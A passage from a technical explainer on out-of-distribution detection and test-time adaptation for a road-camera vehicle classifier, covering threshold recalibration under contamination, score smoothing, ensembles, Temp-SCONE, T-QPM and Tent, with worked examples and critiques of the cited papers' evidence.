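If ID scores fall instead, the estimate may be too low. For the estimate to be safe, Balachandran requires

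$$(1-\pi)\,d \ge \pi\,\ell$$

where $d$ is the amount by which the share of ID p-values above 0.5 falls short of one half, and $\ell$ is the share of OOD p-values above 0.5. Nobody can check this without labels. The operator can avoid the condition by choosing a maximum contamination rate in advance and using it as $\pi_{\text{up}}$, but a herd of deer could exceed that maximum.

The allowances for chance also require long windows. With a 5% target and the same confidence parameter, a window of fewer than about 930 inputs gives an infinite threshold even if the estimated contamination is zero. Bursts make this worse, because 100 images of one herd carry much less information than images of 100 separate animals. Balachandran derives a larger allowance for dependent data, but with blocks of 100 inputs in a window of 4,000 it is about 0.4, so the detector would flag nothing. He left it out of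 the experiments, and the 840 runs with bursts still averaged 4.1% false alarms.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

The two winters described earlier show the limits of recalibrating without labels. In the first, weather pushes 5% of vehicles into the upper tail of the summer scores. In the second, the vehicles' scores are unchanged, but animals with those same upper-tail scores make up 5% of the stream. Because the overall distribution of scores is the same in both winters, any method that uses only unlabelled scores must set the same threshold for both.

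Take a target of $\alpha = 10\%$ and let $\lambda_0$ be the summer threshold. In the first winter, the share of vehicles above $\lambda_0$ is

$$\pi + \alpha(1-\pi) = 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95 = 14.5\%$$

To bring false alarms down to 10%, the method has to raise the threshold until only 10/14.5, or 69%, of those vehicles are still above it. In the second winter, the animals have the same distribution of scores above $\lambda_0$, so the detector catches only 69% of them. In general, the share it can catch is at most

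$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With labels, the operator would keep $\lambda_0$ in the second winter and catch every animal.

The last column of the next table shows how many OOD inputs CDC caught in the median run, as a percentage of the number caught with the threshold from held-out test data.

| OOD share | Cap, 5% target | Cap, 10% target | CDC, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
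| 1% | 84% | 92% | 81% |
| 5% | 51% | 69% | 75% |
| 10% | 34% | 53% | 54% |

CDC's results exceed the cap in two rows. This is possible because the cap limits what a method can *guarantee* in the worst case, and the OOD inputs in the experiments were easier to tell apart than in the worst case. Balachandran therefore notes that being close to the cap doesn't mean CDC is nearly optimal on his data. In the worst case, the plain 90% quantile of the mixed stream reaches the cap exactly if the window is large.

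### Getting past the cap

The detection rate for easy outliers can exceed the cap because they still score above a slightly raised threshold. With a 5% target and 5% contamination, the cap is 51%. CDC with the correct $\pi$ and no allowances would catch 75% of OOD inputs if their scores follow N(3,1), and 95% if they follow N(6,1). It still can't flag more than $\alpha(1-\pi)$ of the traffic. With 20% contamination that is 4% of the traffic, or at most a fifth of the OOD inputs, however high they score. An operator who sees two separate groups of scores could put the threshold in the gap and catch the whole upper group, but this assumes that the upper group is OOD and not drifted in-distribution data, such as images of snow-covered lorries.

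It can also help to assume that drift shifts all in-distribution scores equally. If snow raises all vehicle scores by the same amount, the median check described earlier can distinguish its effect from that of a few animals.

Assumptions about the OOD inputs alone are not enough. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows why data can't determine a mixture's proportions without further assumptions. For example, a stream with 5% animals has the same distribution as one with 10% unknown inputs, half of which look exactly like vehicles. The usual way out is *irreducibility*, which *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) attributes to Blanchard and colleagues. It rules out such a hidden ID-like part in the OOD distribution, and the ID share is then the smallest ratio between the density of the stream and the density of ID inputs:

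$$1-\pi = \min_s \frac{f_{\text{stream}}(s)}{f_{\text{ID}}(s)}$$

In the second winter, the stream's density below $\lambda_0$ is 95% of the summer density, so the formula correctly gives $\pi = 5\%$. But with the same summer density, it also gives 5% in the first winter, when there are no animals. The formula requires the *current* density of ID scores, and estimating that takes either confirmed recent ID inputs or an assumption about how those scores have drifted.

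Labelling a few inputs is often less work. With the 10% target, the inputs above $\lambda_0$ are all vehicles in the first winter, but 34% are animals in the second. A reviewer who checks ten of these inputs at random in the second winter has a 1.5% chance of finding no animals. Real winters can bring both snow and deer, and measuring how much each contributes takes a larger sample.

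## Keeping scores consistent over time: smoothing, ensembles and training penalties

The methods so far adjust the threshold without changing the scores. But scores can be noisy from one image to the next, or jump when someone updates the model, and then a well-placed threshold still gives erratic decisions. An operator can steady the scores by averaging them over time, combining models from different dates, or training the model to avoid sudden changes in confidence.

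### Smoothing the scores

An exponential average keeps a running value $m_t$ and moves it a little towards each new score $s_t$:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, s_t$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the newest score has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and so on. If ID scores are independent, their standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{0.1/1.9}$, or 23%, of its original size. Neighbouring images share the same light and weather, though, so their scores are usually correlated. If the correlation is $\rho$ between neighbours and $\rho^k$ between scores $k$ steps apart, the standard deviation falls to

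$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta\rho}{1-\beta\rho}}$$

of its original size. For $\rho = 0.8$ that is 57%, so smoothing removes less than half of the noise.

Smoothing also delays the response to lasting changes. After $n$ inputs, the average reflects $1-0.9^n$ of the change, so it takes 22 inputs to reach 90%. A single outlier's spike shrinks to a tenth of its height in the average.

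The operator has to set a new threshold for the smoothed scores. In the earlier example with independent N(0,1) scores for ID inputs, the smoothed scores almost never reach the old threshold of 1.645, and a 5% false alarm rate requires a threshold of about 0.38. *LEAD-Drift* (2026), which applies an exponential average to a risk score for drift, also tunes its alarm threshold on the smoothed values. It gives each new score a weight of $2/(W+1)$, where $W$ is a window size, so $\beta = 0.9$ corresponds to $W = 19$.

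If deer scores follow N(3,1), the effect on detection depends on how many deer images arrive in a row:

| Position in a run of deer images | Miss rate, raw scores | Miss rate, smoothed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.8% | 63% |
| 2nd | 8.8% | 20% |
| 3rd | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| 4th | 8.8% | 0.2% |

The detector will probably miss a deer that appears in only one image, but it will almost certainly catch a herd. The average stays high after the herd has gone, so after ten deer images, each of the next 15 vehicles is more likely to be flagged than accepted. Ordinary false alarms also cluster, with the detector still flagging 5% of vehicles but now in runs that average nearly three.

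Smoothing therefore makes sense only if neighbouring inputs tend to be of the same kind. *Smoothing and Learning for Movement-Robust RSS-Based Spoofing Detection* (2026) relies on this condition to detect wireless attackers who imitate a legitimate device. Each sender transmits tens or hundreds of frames in a row, so a score that differs from its neighbours is probably an error. On the road, the condition holds for successive frames of one animal but not for successive road users. The camera should track each object and average its scores separately, so that a deer's score doesn't mix with those of the cars around it.

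The same paper describes a median filter as an alternative. A median of the latest five scores ignores up to two outliers in a row and moves to a new level by the third input after a lasting change. The paper's version centres the window on the score it corrects, so a live system would have to wait for later frames before deciding.

In video, where abnormal events last many frames, smoothing can improve the ranking. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that averaging each frame's score with its neighbours raised the frame-level AUC from 0.61 to 0.68 for one detector and from 0.63 to 0.71 for another. The researchers left smoothing out of their main comparisons, which was sensible because a smoothed detector can beat an unsmoothed one whose underlying score is just as good. Smoothing worsens the ranking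 for isolated events. In the deer example, it lowers the AUROC for single deer images from 0.983 to 0.82.

AUROC also doesn't measure how late an alarm comes. For this reason, *Low-count Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) compares exponential averages with running means, medians, maxima and minima by time to detection. A running maximum raises the alarm at the first high score but keeps it on until that score leaves the window. A running minimum raises the alarm only once every score in the window is high.

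A detector can be good at ranking abnormal data above normal data and still raise alarms late. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, the detector with the best AUROC took 272 steps on average to raise its first alarm after a fault began, while the quickest took 49. The slow detector's threshold was the highest score in the held-out ID data, and most abnormal scores didn't exceed it until late in an episode.

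Short detection delays can also be misleading. When the fault was a delay in the agent's observations, the fastest detector took 73 steps to detect it but had an AUROC of 0.533, barely better than chance. A detector that flagged 5% of inputs at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps, so detection delays can be compared only at equal false alarm rates.

### Testing a whole window

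Some faults don't show up in the score of any single image. If a camera gets stuck and sends the same frame again and again, each frame shows an ordinary road, and the average of their scores stays low. Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, built a detector that tests whether a sequence of images is normal:

1. Take a window of 16 consecutive frames.
2. Choose a change at random: play the frames at double speed, shuffle them, reverse them all, reverse only the second half, or leave them as they are.
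3. Ask a network trained on normal windows which change it was. The network's prediction error is the window's score.
4. Compare this score with the scores of held-out normal windows to get a conformal p-value.
5. Repeat with new random changes and combine the p-values. The driving tests used 20.

The network has learned how a normal scene moves, so it can usually distinguish a reversed drive from an ordinary one. When the video just repeats a single frame, all five versions look the same and the network does no better than chance.

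Kaur and colleagues combine the p-values using Fisher's method, which computes $-2\sum_i \log p_i$. If the $n$ p-values are independent and uniform, the result follows a chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. Combining is necessary because the driving tests had only 13 held-out recordings, with one window drawn from each, so a single p-value could never be lower than 1/14, or 7.1%.

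The next table gives the average number of windows between the start of abnormal conditions and the first alarm, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal windows. The comparison detector, from *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021), uses optical flow, the apparent motion between frames.

| Condition | CODiT | Optical flow |
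|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.15 | 5.33 |
| Fog | 0 | 5.37 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 |
| Night | 1.41 | 85.4 |

Kaur and colleagues created these conditions with software that gradually added weather or darkness to simulated drives. They also tested replays of a frozen frame and real videos of skidding cars. CODiT ranked windows better than the optical-flow detector in these tests, but they report no delays for them. Feng and colleagues had already found that longer sequences help, as their F1 score on simulated rain rose from 0.57 to 0.98 when they used optical flow over six steps instead of one.

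Rain, fog and snow are only covariate drift, so CODiT would be more useful on the road as a monitor for changed conditions or a stuck camera, with a separate detector for deer.

CODiT's false alarm guarantee covers only a single window. For a whole stream, the theory requires a new calibration set for every window, but Kaur and colleagues reuse one set because using a new one each time would be too slow. The proof also treats a window's p-values as independent, although a normal but unusual window can make all of them low. Even so, the average false alarm rate stayed close to the target in their tests with larger calibration sets.

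### Combining models from different dates

An operator who updates the classifier every month can keep the old versions and combine them, usually by running every version, or *member*, on each image and averaging the class probabilities. OOD scores need a common scale before averaging, because an energy of −7 can be normal for one member and unusual for another. Replacing each score with its percentile among that member's recent ID scores provides that scale.

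Averaging removes only the noise that members don't share. If the noise in $M$ members has pairwise correlation $r$, its standard deviation falls to

$$\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{M}}$$

of its original size. With five members, this is 45% for $r = 0$ but 92% for $r = 0.8$. Monthly versions of the same network tend to make similar mistakes, so five times the computation may bring little benefit.

Averaging the *weights* produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one member. Some test-time adaptation methods use a running average of weights as a "teacher" that supplies pseudo-labels. Weight averaging is safe only for networks that have stayed close to a common starting point. Suppose one network uses unit A to detect wheels and unit B to detect windows, and a separately trained network does the reverse. Both work, but in the averaged network each unit responds to a mixture of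 wheels and windows. After averaging, the operator has to recompute the reference memory and the threshold because the features have changed.

Equal weights make sense only if every member is about as useful as the others. With recent labels, the operator can give member $m$ the weight

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-cL_m}}{\sum_j e^{-cL_j}}$$

where $L_m$ is the number of mistakes it made on, say, the latest 50 labelled vehicles, and $c$ controls how strongly mistakes count. If the July, October and January members made 10, 6 and 3 mistakes and $c = 0.5$, their weights are 2%, 18% and 80%.

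The operator has to count only mistakes from a recent window. If the count included all mistakes since deployment, the July member might be 200 mistakes behind by the end of winter, and summer could be over before it caught up. With a window of 50, it can recover within 50 labelled vehicles. Confidence is a poor substitute for labels, since a member that confidently calls a deer a bicycle would get more weight.

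Old members are most useful when drift recurs, since last January's member was already trained on images of lorries in snow. When a change is permanent, old members slow the system's adaptation. After the road authority reclassifies electric bicycles as motorcycles, an ensemble of five equally weighted monthly members continues to classify them by the old rule until three members have been trained on the new one, which takes three months.

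The same problem arises if the operator averages score statistics instead of models. Suppose vehicle scores follow N(0,1) in summer and N(1.5,1) in winter. The correct thresholds, which flag 5% of vehicles in each season, are 1.645 and 3.145. Their average, 2.395, flags 0.8% of vehicles in summer and 18.5% in winter. Keeping separate statistics for each condition, like the separate windows described earlier, avoids this.

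Disagreement between members provides information that their average hides. A common measure is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

$$D = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If one member gives "lorry" a probability of 99% and another gives "bus" 99%, $D$ is 0.64. If both give each class 50%, as they might for an ambiguous image, the average prediction is the same but $D$ is zero because their predictions are identical.

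When ensemble members come from different dates, which members disagree also matters. If the summer members predict "lorry" and the winter members predict "bus", the appearance of one of these classes has probably changed. If the split is unrelated to the members' dates, the object may be unknown. However, related members can all give the same wrong answer for a deer, so low disagreement doesn't prove that an input is ID. Disagreement can also be slow to appear. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a detector based on disagreement took an average of 132 steps to raise an alarm, more than twice as long as the quickest detector.

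### Average thresholded confidence

A training penalty needs a measure of how confident the model is at each point in time. One candidate is average thresholded confidence (ATC). *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced ATC to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. The method uses labelled held-out data to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate. It then estimates the error rate on the new data as the share of new inputs below the same threshold.

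Suppose the summer classifier gets 8% of held-out images wrong, and 8% of all held-out images have a confidence below 0.62. If 20% of vehicle images are below 0.62 in January, the estimated error rate is 20%. This works as long as the classifier becomes less confident when it becomes less accurate. If it is confidently wrong about snowy lorries, the estimate will be too low. OOD inputs also distort the estimate. If 5% of the stream consists of deer, all with low confidence, the estimate rises to 24%, although the classifier is no worse at naming vehicles.

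### Temp-SCONE

Temp-SCONE (Naiknaware and colleagues) extends SCONE (Bai and colleagues), which keeps a margin between ID data and the rejection boundary. SCONE trains on labelled ID images and an unlabelled stream. It pushes the energy of as many stream inputs as possible above 0, where the detector rejects them, while keeping the energy of nearly all labelled ID images below a negative margin.

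Suppose the margin is −5 and a clean car has an energy of −7. If snow adds 3, the car's energy rises to −4, and the detector still accepts it. Without the margin, training might leave the clean car at −1, and snow would raise it to +2, which is in the deer's range.

Temp-SCONE adds a penalty for changes in confidence between timesteps. Let $s_t^{\text{ID}}$ and $s_t^{\text{cov}}$ be the confidence measures for clean and shifted ID images at time $t$. The penalty is

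$$L_t = w_t\left(\left[s_{t-1}^{\text{ID}} - s_t^{\text{ID}}\right]_+ + \left[s_t^{\text{cov}} - s_{t-1}^{\text{cov}}\right]_+\right)$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values by zero, and $w_t$ grows when the changes are large. It punishes the model for losing confidence on clean images and for gaining confidence on shifted ones. If average confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.86 on clean images and rises from 0.60 to 0.65 on shifted ones, the bracket equals 0.09.

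This asymmetry can prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar-looking images, but it also penalises a classifier that has properly learned to recognise cars in snow. The ATC formula penalises the opposite of what the paper's text describes, because the paper defines ATC as the share of inputs *below* the confidence threshold, which falls as the model becomes more confident. The version based on average confidence does not have this problem.

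Naiknaware and colleagues tested a vision transformer and a convolutional network on CLEAR, a set of photographs from ten successive periods, and on the Yearbook portraits. On CLEAR, the penalty made the transformer more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, and the ATC version had the lowest FPR95 in the later periods. The convolutional network also did better on corrupted images, but it was slightly less accurate on clean ones at first, and its OOD detection results were mixed. On Yearbook, the penalty made the transformer's results smoother and improved them in the early and middle periods. The paper presents all these gains as curves, without numbers.

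In another experiment, which used four unrelated image sets in sequence, the penalty brought no consistent gain. Naiknaware and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to SCONE's, but acknowledge that both methods fail. The convolutional network's accuracy on clean images fell from about 93% on the first set to 5% on the second, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The transformer's fell from 83% to 9%. The convolutional network recovered to about 75% on the third set, which has the same ten classes as the first, so the networks may still have been using the first set's labels.

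The tables from this experiment also show how much results vary by chance. The penalty is zero at the first timestep by definition, so all versions of the method should do equally well there. With blurred images as the shifted data and house numbers as OOD inputs, the convolutional network's FPR95 at that step was 65.0% for SCONE, 65.3% for the ATC version and 50.0% for the average-confidence version. If chance alone can produce a 15-point gap, the small gaps between the curves for CLEAR and Yearbook may also be due to chance.

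### T-QPM

T-QPM, from Naiknaware and Sekeh, changes how the score combines its parts and leaves the network unchanged. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors in a shared space, and requires a caption for every image.

At each timestep, T-QPM takes the labelled ID images of each class and averages their predicted class probabilities. These averages, or *prototypes*, describe what a typical prediction for a car or a bus looks like in that period. The OOD score then combines four comparisons:

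- Image with class names: low similarity raises the score.
- Image with the current prototypes: low similarity raises the score.
- Caption with class names: high similarity *raises* the score.
- Caption with the current prototypes: high similarity also raises the score.

The caption terms are meant to catch images whose captions sound familiar but whose content does not match. But an accurate caption such as "a car in the snow" also makes a real car look more out-of-distribution. Road-camera images have no captions, so another model would have to write them.

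Training adjusts only two numbers, the weights of the two prototype comparisons. The loss penalizes misclassification, differences in score between clean and corrupted copies of an image, and changes in the share of ID images on each side of the threshold. Naiknaware and Sekeh call this share ATC too, but they compute it from the OOD score instead of the classifier's confidence. Here the loss penalizes increases and decreases in the share equally.

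T-QPM sets the threshold at the start so that it flags 1% of ID training images, and never changes it. The penalty is meant to keep this threshold valid, but it compares each timestep only with the one before. If the flagged share grows by one percentage point at each of nine steps, each penalty is small, yet the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 10%.

T-QPM had an FPR95 of 17.42% at the third timestep and 20.51% at the ninth on CLEAR100, the hundred-class version of CLEAR, with everyday photographs from COCO as OOD inputs. DPM, the earlier method that T-QPM builds on, had 41.53% and 46.73%. The next table compares the first and last of the ten timesteps. Core50 contains footage of objects in sessions with different backgrounds, and Visual Genome is another set of everyday photographs.

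| ID data | OOD data | T-QPM, first | T-QPM, last | DPM, first | DPM, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR100 | COCO | 13.64 | 20.50 | 41.46 | 47.66 |
| CLEAR100 | Visual Genome | 12.85 | 19.45 | 44.30 | 50.89 |
| CLEAR10 | Visual Genome | 12.20 | 14.50 | 23.00 | 40.50 |
| Core50 | COCO | 6.10 | 11.00 | 16.50 | 26.50 |

T-QPM outperformed DPM throughout, but the claim that it degrades much more slowly holds only for some of the data. On CLEAR100 with COCO, T-QPM's FPR95 rose by 6.9 points and DPM's by 6.2. T-QPM already had its advantage there at the start, so a penalty on changes over time can't explain it.

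### Problems with the T-QPM evidence

FPR95 doesn't test the fixed threshold, because it is computed with a separate threshold set on the test images. To test the fixed threshold, Naiknaware and Sekeh would have to report its false alarm rate at each timestep and compare it with a threshold that is simply reset. They could do the reset with the labelled ID images that T-QPM already uses at every timestep. The same applies to Temp-SCONE, which also trains on labelled images at every step.

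Some of T-QPM's reported numbers contradict each other. The main results give an FPR95 of 17.42% on CLEAR100 with COCO at the third timestep. The ablation, which removes parts of the loss to measure their effect, gives 10.28% for the full model on the same data and network. A separate test of the loss weights shows that this 10.28% is also from the third timestep. The ablation includes an extra OOD loss that isn't in the method's stated formula. Without that loss, the FPR95 is 16.82%, close to the main result, so the 10.28% may come from a different version of the method.

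The ablation also conflicts with the description of the training. The classification loss depends only on the frozen CLIP networks and not on the two trainable weights, so removing it should change nothing, but in the ablation, removing it raises FPR95 from 10.28% to 21.72%. The experiments section mentions a trainable "projection module", which might explain the difference, but the method section doesn't describe one.

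The comparisons between a larger and a smaller version of CLIP also show unusual regularities. For two rival methods, MCM and LoCoOp, all 60 FPR95 values are exactly 2.0 points higher with the smaller network. On Core50, T-QPM's values with the smaller network are 1.10 times those with the larger one at the early timestep and 1.12 times at the late timestep, for all five OOD datasets. Separate measurements would not normally follow such patterns, and until the authors explain them, these comparisons are weak evidence.

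### A bound in the wrong direction

Both papers support their penalties with the same theorem about how the classification error on shifted inputs changes from one timestep to the next. With the other terms collected in $B_t$, it has the form

$$\text{Err}_{t+1} - \text{Err}_t \ge B_t + \text{Conf}_t - \text{Conf}_{t+1}$$

where $\text{Conf}$ is the model's maximum confidence. This is a *lower* bound, so it limits how much the error can fall and says nothing about how much it can rise.

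If $B_t = -0.3$ and confidence falls by 0.1, the theorem implies that the error can fall by at most 0.2. If a penalty keeps confidence constant, this limit rises to 0.3, which allows a larger improvement but doesn't rule out an increase in error. Showing that stable confidence reduces error would require an upper bound on the change in error. Rising confidence would loosen the limit further, so the theorem isn't an argument for stability either. It also concerns detectors based on softmax confidence, while Temp-SCONE uses energy and T-QPM uses a score with four parts.

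### Consistently wrong

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. If a classifier labels every sledge a bicycle with 95% confidence, week after week, its confidence never changes, so its consistency penalty is zero. Smoothing won't correct the mistake, and related ensemble members may all repeat it. When the road authority reclassifies electric bicycles, the model's predictions should change, but a penalty on large changes in confidence may slow that update.

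Decision churn has the same limitation unless the operator also knows the correct answers. On a fixed set of 1,000 labelled images, an update that changes 50 decisions might correct 40 mistakes and introduce 10, or correct 10 and introduce 40. Churn is 5% in both cases, but the first update leaves 30 fewer mistakes and the second leaves 30 more.

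## Adapting the classifier by entropy minimisation: Tent

A new threshold or smoother scores will not stop a classifier from mistaking snowy lorries for buses. The classifier itself has to change, but labels for the snowy images may be weeks away. Test-time adaptation updates the classifier using the unlabelled images. One of its simplest and most widely used methods is Tent, short for "test entropy" (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which is designed to make a network's predictions more confident by changing less than 1% of its parameters. Many of Tent's strengths and weaknesses come from its use of batch normalisation, a common component of image networks.

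### Batch normalisation

A layer of an image network has many *channels*, each of which responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a wheel. Batch normalisation rescales the values $x$ of each channel:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$, and computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of images. It also stores running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, which it normally uses for every input after deployment.

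Suppose a channel's values have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on summer images, and mean 4 and standard deviation 2 on snowy ones. Normalising a value of 6 with the stored summer statistics gives 4, which is far outside the usual range. Using statistics from the snowy images instead gives 1, an ordinary value that the next layer can handle.

The simplest adaptation therefore replaces the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ with those of the current batch. It needs no labels or further training. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) found that it made classifiers more accurate on artificially corrupted images, and that batches of 100 gave most of the benefit. Reusing the first batch's statistics for all later images with the same corruption worked almost as well. A road camera could therefore use statistics from recent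 images to classify each vehicle without waiting for a batch to fill.

Replacing statistics that still fit the data makes results worse. Nado and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. Results also got worse for a network pre-trained on 300 million images, possibly because its stored statistics already reflected many kinds of corruption.

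An operator can also blend the two sets of statistics. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) treats the stored statistics as if they came from $N$ extra images. For a batch of $n$ images, Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, give the blended mean as

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

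and the variance is blended in the same way. With $N = 16$, a batch of 64 has 80% of the weight and a single image only 6%.

### How Tent works

Tent uses batch statistics and also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

1. Discard the stored statistics and freeze every parameter except the scales and shifts.
2. Run a batch of $B$ images through the network, computing $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the batch in each layer, and output the predictions.
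3. Compute the mean entropy of the predictions, where $p_{ic}$ is the probability of class $c$ for image $i$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c} p_{ic}\log p_{ic}$$

4. Take one gradient step on all scales and shifts to reduce $L$.
5. Keep the updated network for the next batch.

Entropy is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 100%, and largest when all classes are equally likely. Tent updates the network after making predictions on a batch, so each update affects only later batches. The update adds one backward pass per batch.

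Wang and colleagues chose to update only the scales and shifts because changing more of the network is risky without labels. Updating all the parameters never improved on the original network. Updating only the last layer helped at first, but accuracy fell with further steps.

### What an entropy step does

With two classes, the network's output is a single logit $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. The gradient of the entropy is

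$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.70$, $z$ is 0.847 and the gradient is −0.178. A gradient descent step with learning rate 1 raises $z$ to 1.025 and $p$ to about 0.74. This happens whether or not the prediction is right, because the true label doesn't appear in the formula.

If the prediction is right, the step reduces the log loss, $-\log$ of the probability given to the true class, by 0.050. If it is wrong, the loss rises by 0.128. The step therefore lowers the average loss only if predictions made with 70% confidence are right more than about 72% of the time.

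Tent can correct mistakes only because all images share the same scales and shifts. If each logit were adjusted separately, minimising entropy would push it further from zero and never change the predicted class. Suppose a network gives three snowy images logits of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.2 for "lorry" against "bus", which correspond to lorry probabilities of 82%, 73% and 45%. For simplicity, suppose Tent adjusts only one shift, which is added to all three logits. The first two images pull the shift up more strongly than the third pulls it down, and after two steps of size 1 it is 0.26. This raises the third image's lorry probability to 52%, which changes its predicted class from bus to lorry.

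Tent has corrected a mistake if all three images show lorries, but has introduced one if the third shows a bus. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) states that the method assumes confident predictions are usually correct. In the two-class case, predictions with about 82% confidence have the most influence on the update. This influence is zero at 50% and small at 99%, so a group of fairly confident mistakes can shift the whole network in the wrong direction.

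### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply 15 artificial corruptions to small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The table gives error rates in percent at the highest of five severity levels. The network first adapted to the whole test set and then classified it again.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8 | 67.2 |
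| Batch statistics only | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 |

Batch statistics alone account for 89% of Tent's improvement on CIFAR-10-C and 82% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, the corresponding set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Tent adapted while it classified. Its average error over all severity levels was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for batch statistics alone. Tent's result was the best published at the time, but later methods have had lower error.

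The same paper reports cases where Tent failed. A network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. When most predictions are wrong, making them more confident is unlikely to help. Tent also didn't improve results on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two sets of new photographs without artificial corruption, even though the networks made more errors on them than on the original test sets.

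A drop in entropy is weak evidence that Tent is working. On CIFAR-100-C, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in loss was only 0.22. Lower entropy means that the predictions are more confident, but an operator needs labels to check whether they are also more accurate.

### Where adaptation helps, harms or does nothing

An average over 15 corruptions can hide conditions in which the original network does better. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) therefore compared methods in each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR-10-C. The comparison used 10,000 images per combination, in batches of 200, and started each time from a fresh copy of the same network. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

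| Severity | No adaptation | Batch statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 89.12 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 84.79 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 |

Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average, of which 12.2 came from batch statistics alone. The gain was 28 points for noise, 15 for blur, 8 for digital effects such as JPEG compression, and only 5 for weather, the group most relevant to a road camera. In the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27% to 67%.

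Tent did worse than the original network in 6 of the 75 conditions, and batch statistics alone did worse in 7. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the original network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small. With the mildest brightness change, Tent lost 1.14 points and batch statistics alone lost 0.79. The new statistics therefore caused most of Tent's loss in this case, as they did on ImageNet-v2. Guha Majumdar and Saha, who report these figures, suggest instead that re-estimating the statistics does almost nothing in such conditions and that sharpening confident predictions can overshoot.

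The "inactive" method in the title is EATA, a variant of Tent that learns only from confident, non-redundant images and penalises changes to important parameters. Its accuracy differed from that of batch statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. The likely cause is a setting in this reimplementation that discards an image as redundant if the cosine similarity between its prediction and the running average of earlier predictions is above 0.05. With ten classes and an evenly spread average, the similarity is at least $1/\sqrt{10} = 0.32$, so the filter would discard nearly every image once that average has formed. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.03, so the same limit lets confident predictions through. The result is weak evidence against EATA, but it shows that an adaptation method can stop learning without any visible sign.

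Guha Majumdar and Saha also varied the batch size for six corruptions at two severity levels:

| Batch size | No adaptation | Batch statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 68.51 | 82.27 | 83.82 |
| 128 | 68.51 | 83.35 | 85.06 |
| 512 | 68.51 | 83.62 | 84.77 |

Accuracy with batch statistics alone kept rising with batch size because larger batches give more precise statistics, but Tent's accuracy peaked at a batch size of 128 in 7 of the 12 combinations. Tent may do worse with larger batches because it makes fewer updates. 10,000 images provide about 313 update steps in batches of 32 but only 20 in batches of 512. The study did not vary the number of steps separately, so this explanation is a guess.

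These results come from one network and one set of small images with artificial corruptions. The study did not test batches dominated by a single class, which are common in real driving. No collapse occurred over 256 batches, but longer or less varied streams can be much harder.

### Dependence on the rest of the batch

A network with stored statistics always gives the same prediction for the same image, but with batch statistics the prediction also depends on the other images in the batch. The same van could be classified as a lorry in one batch and a car in another, even if no parameter has changed. *DELTA* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-100-C the batch statistics fluctuated dramatically from batch to batch and were inaccurate in most batches.

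Small batches are one cause. The standard error of a batch mean is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$, so it is four times as large with 32 independent images as with 512. With a single image, the mean is that image's own mean, and subtracting it removes information about how strongly the channel responded overall.

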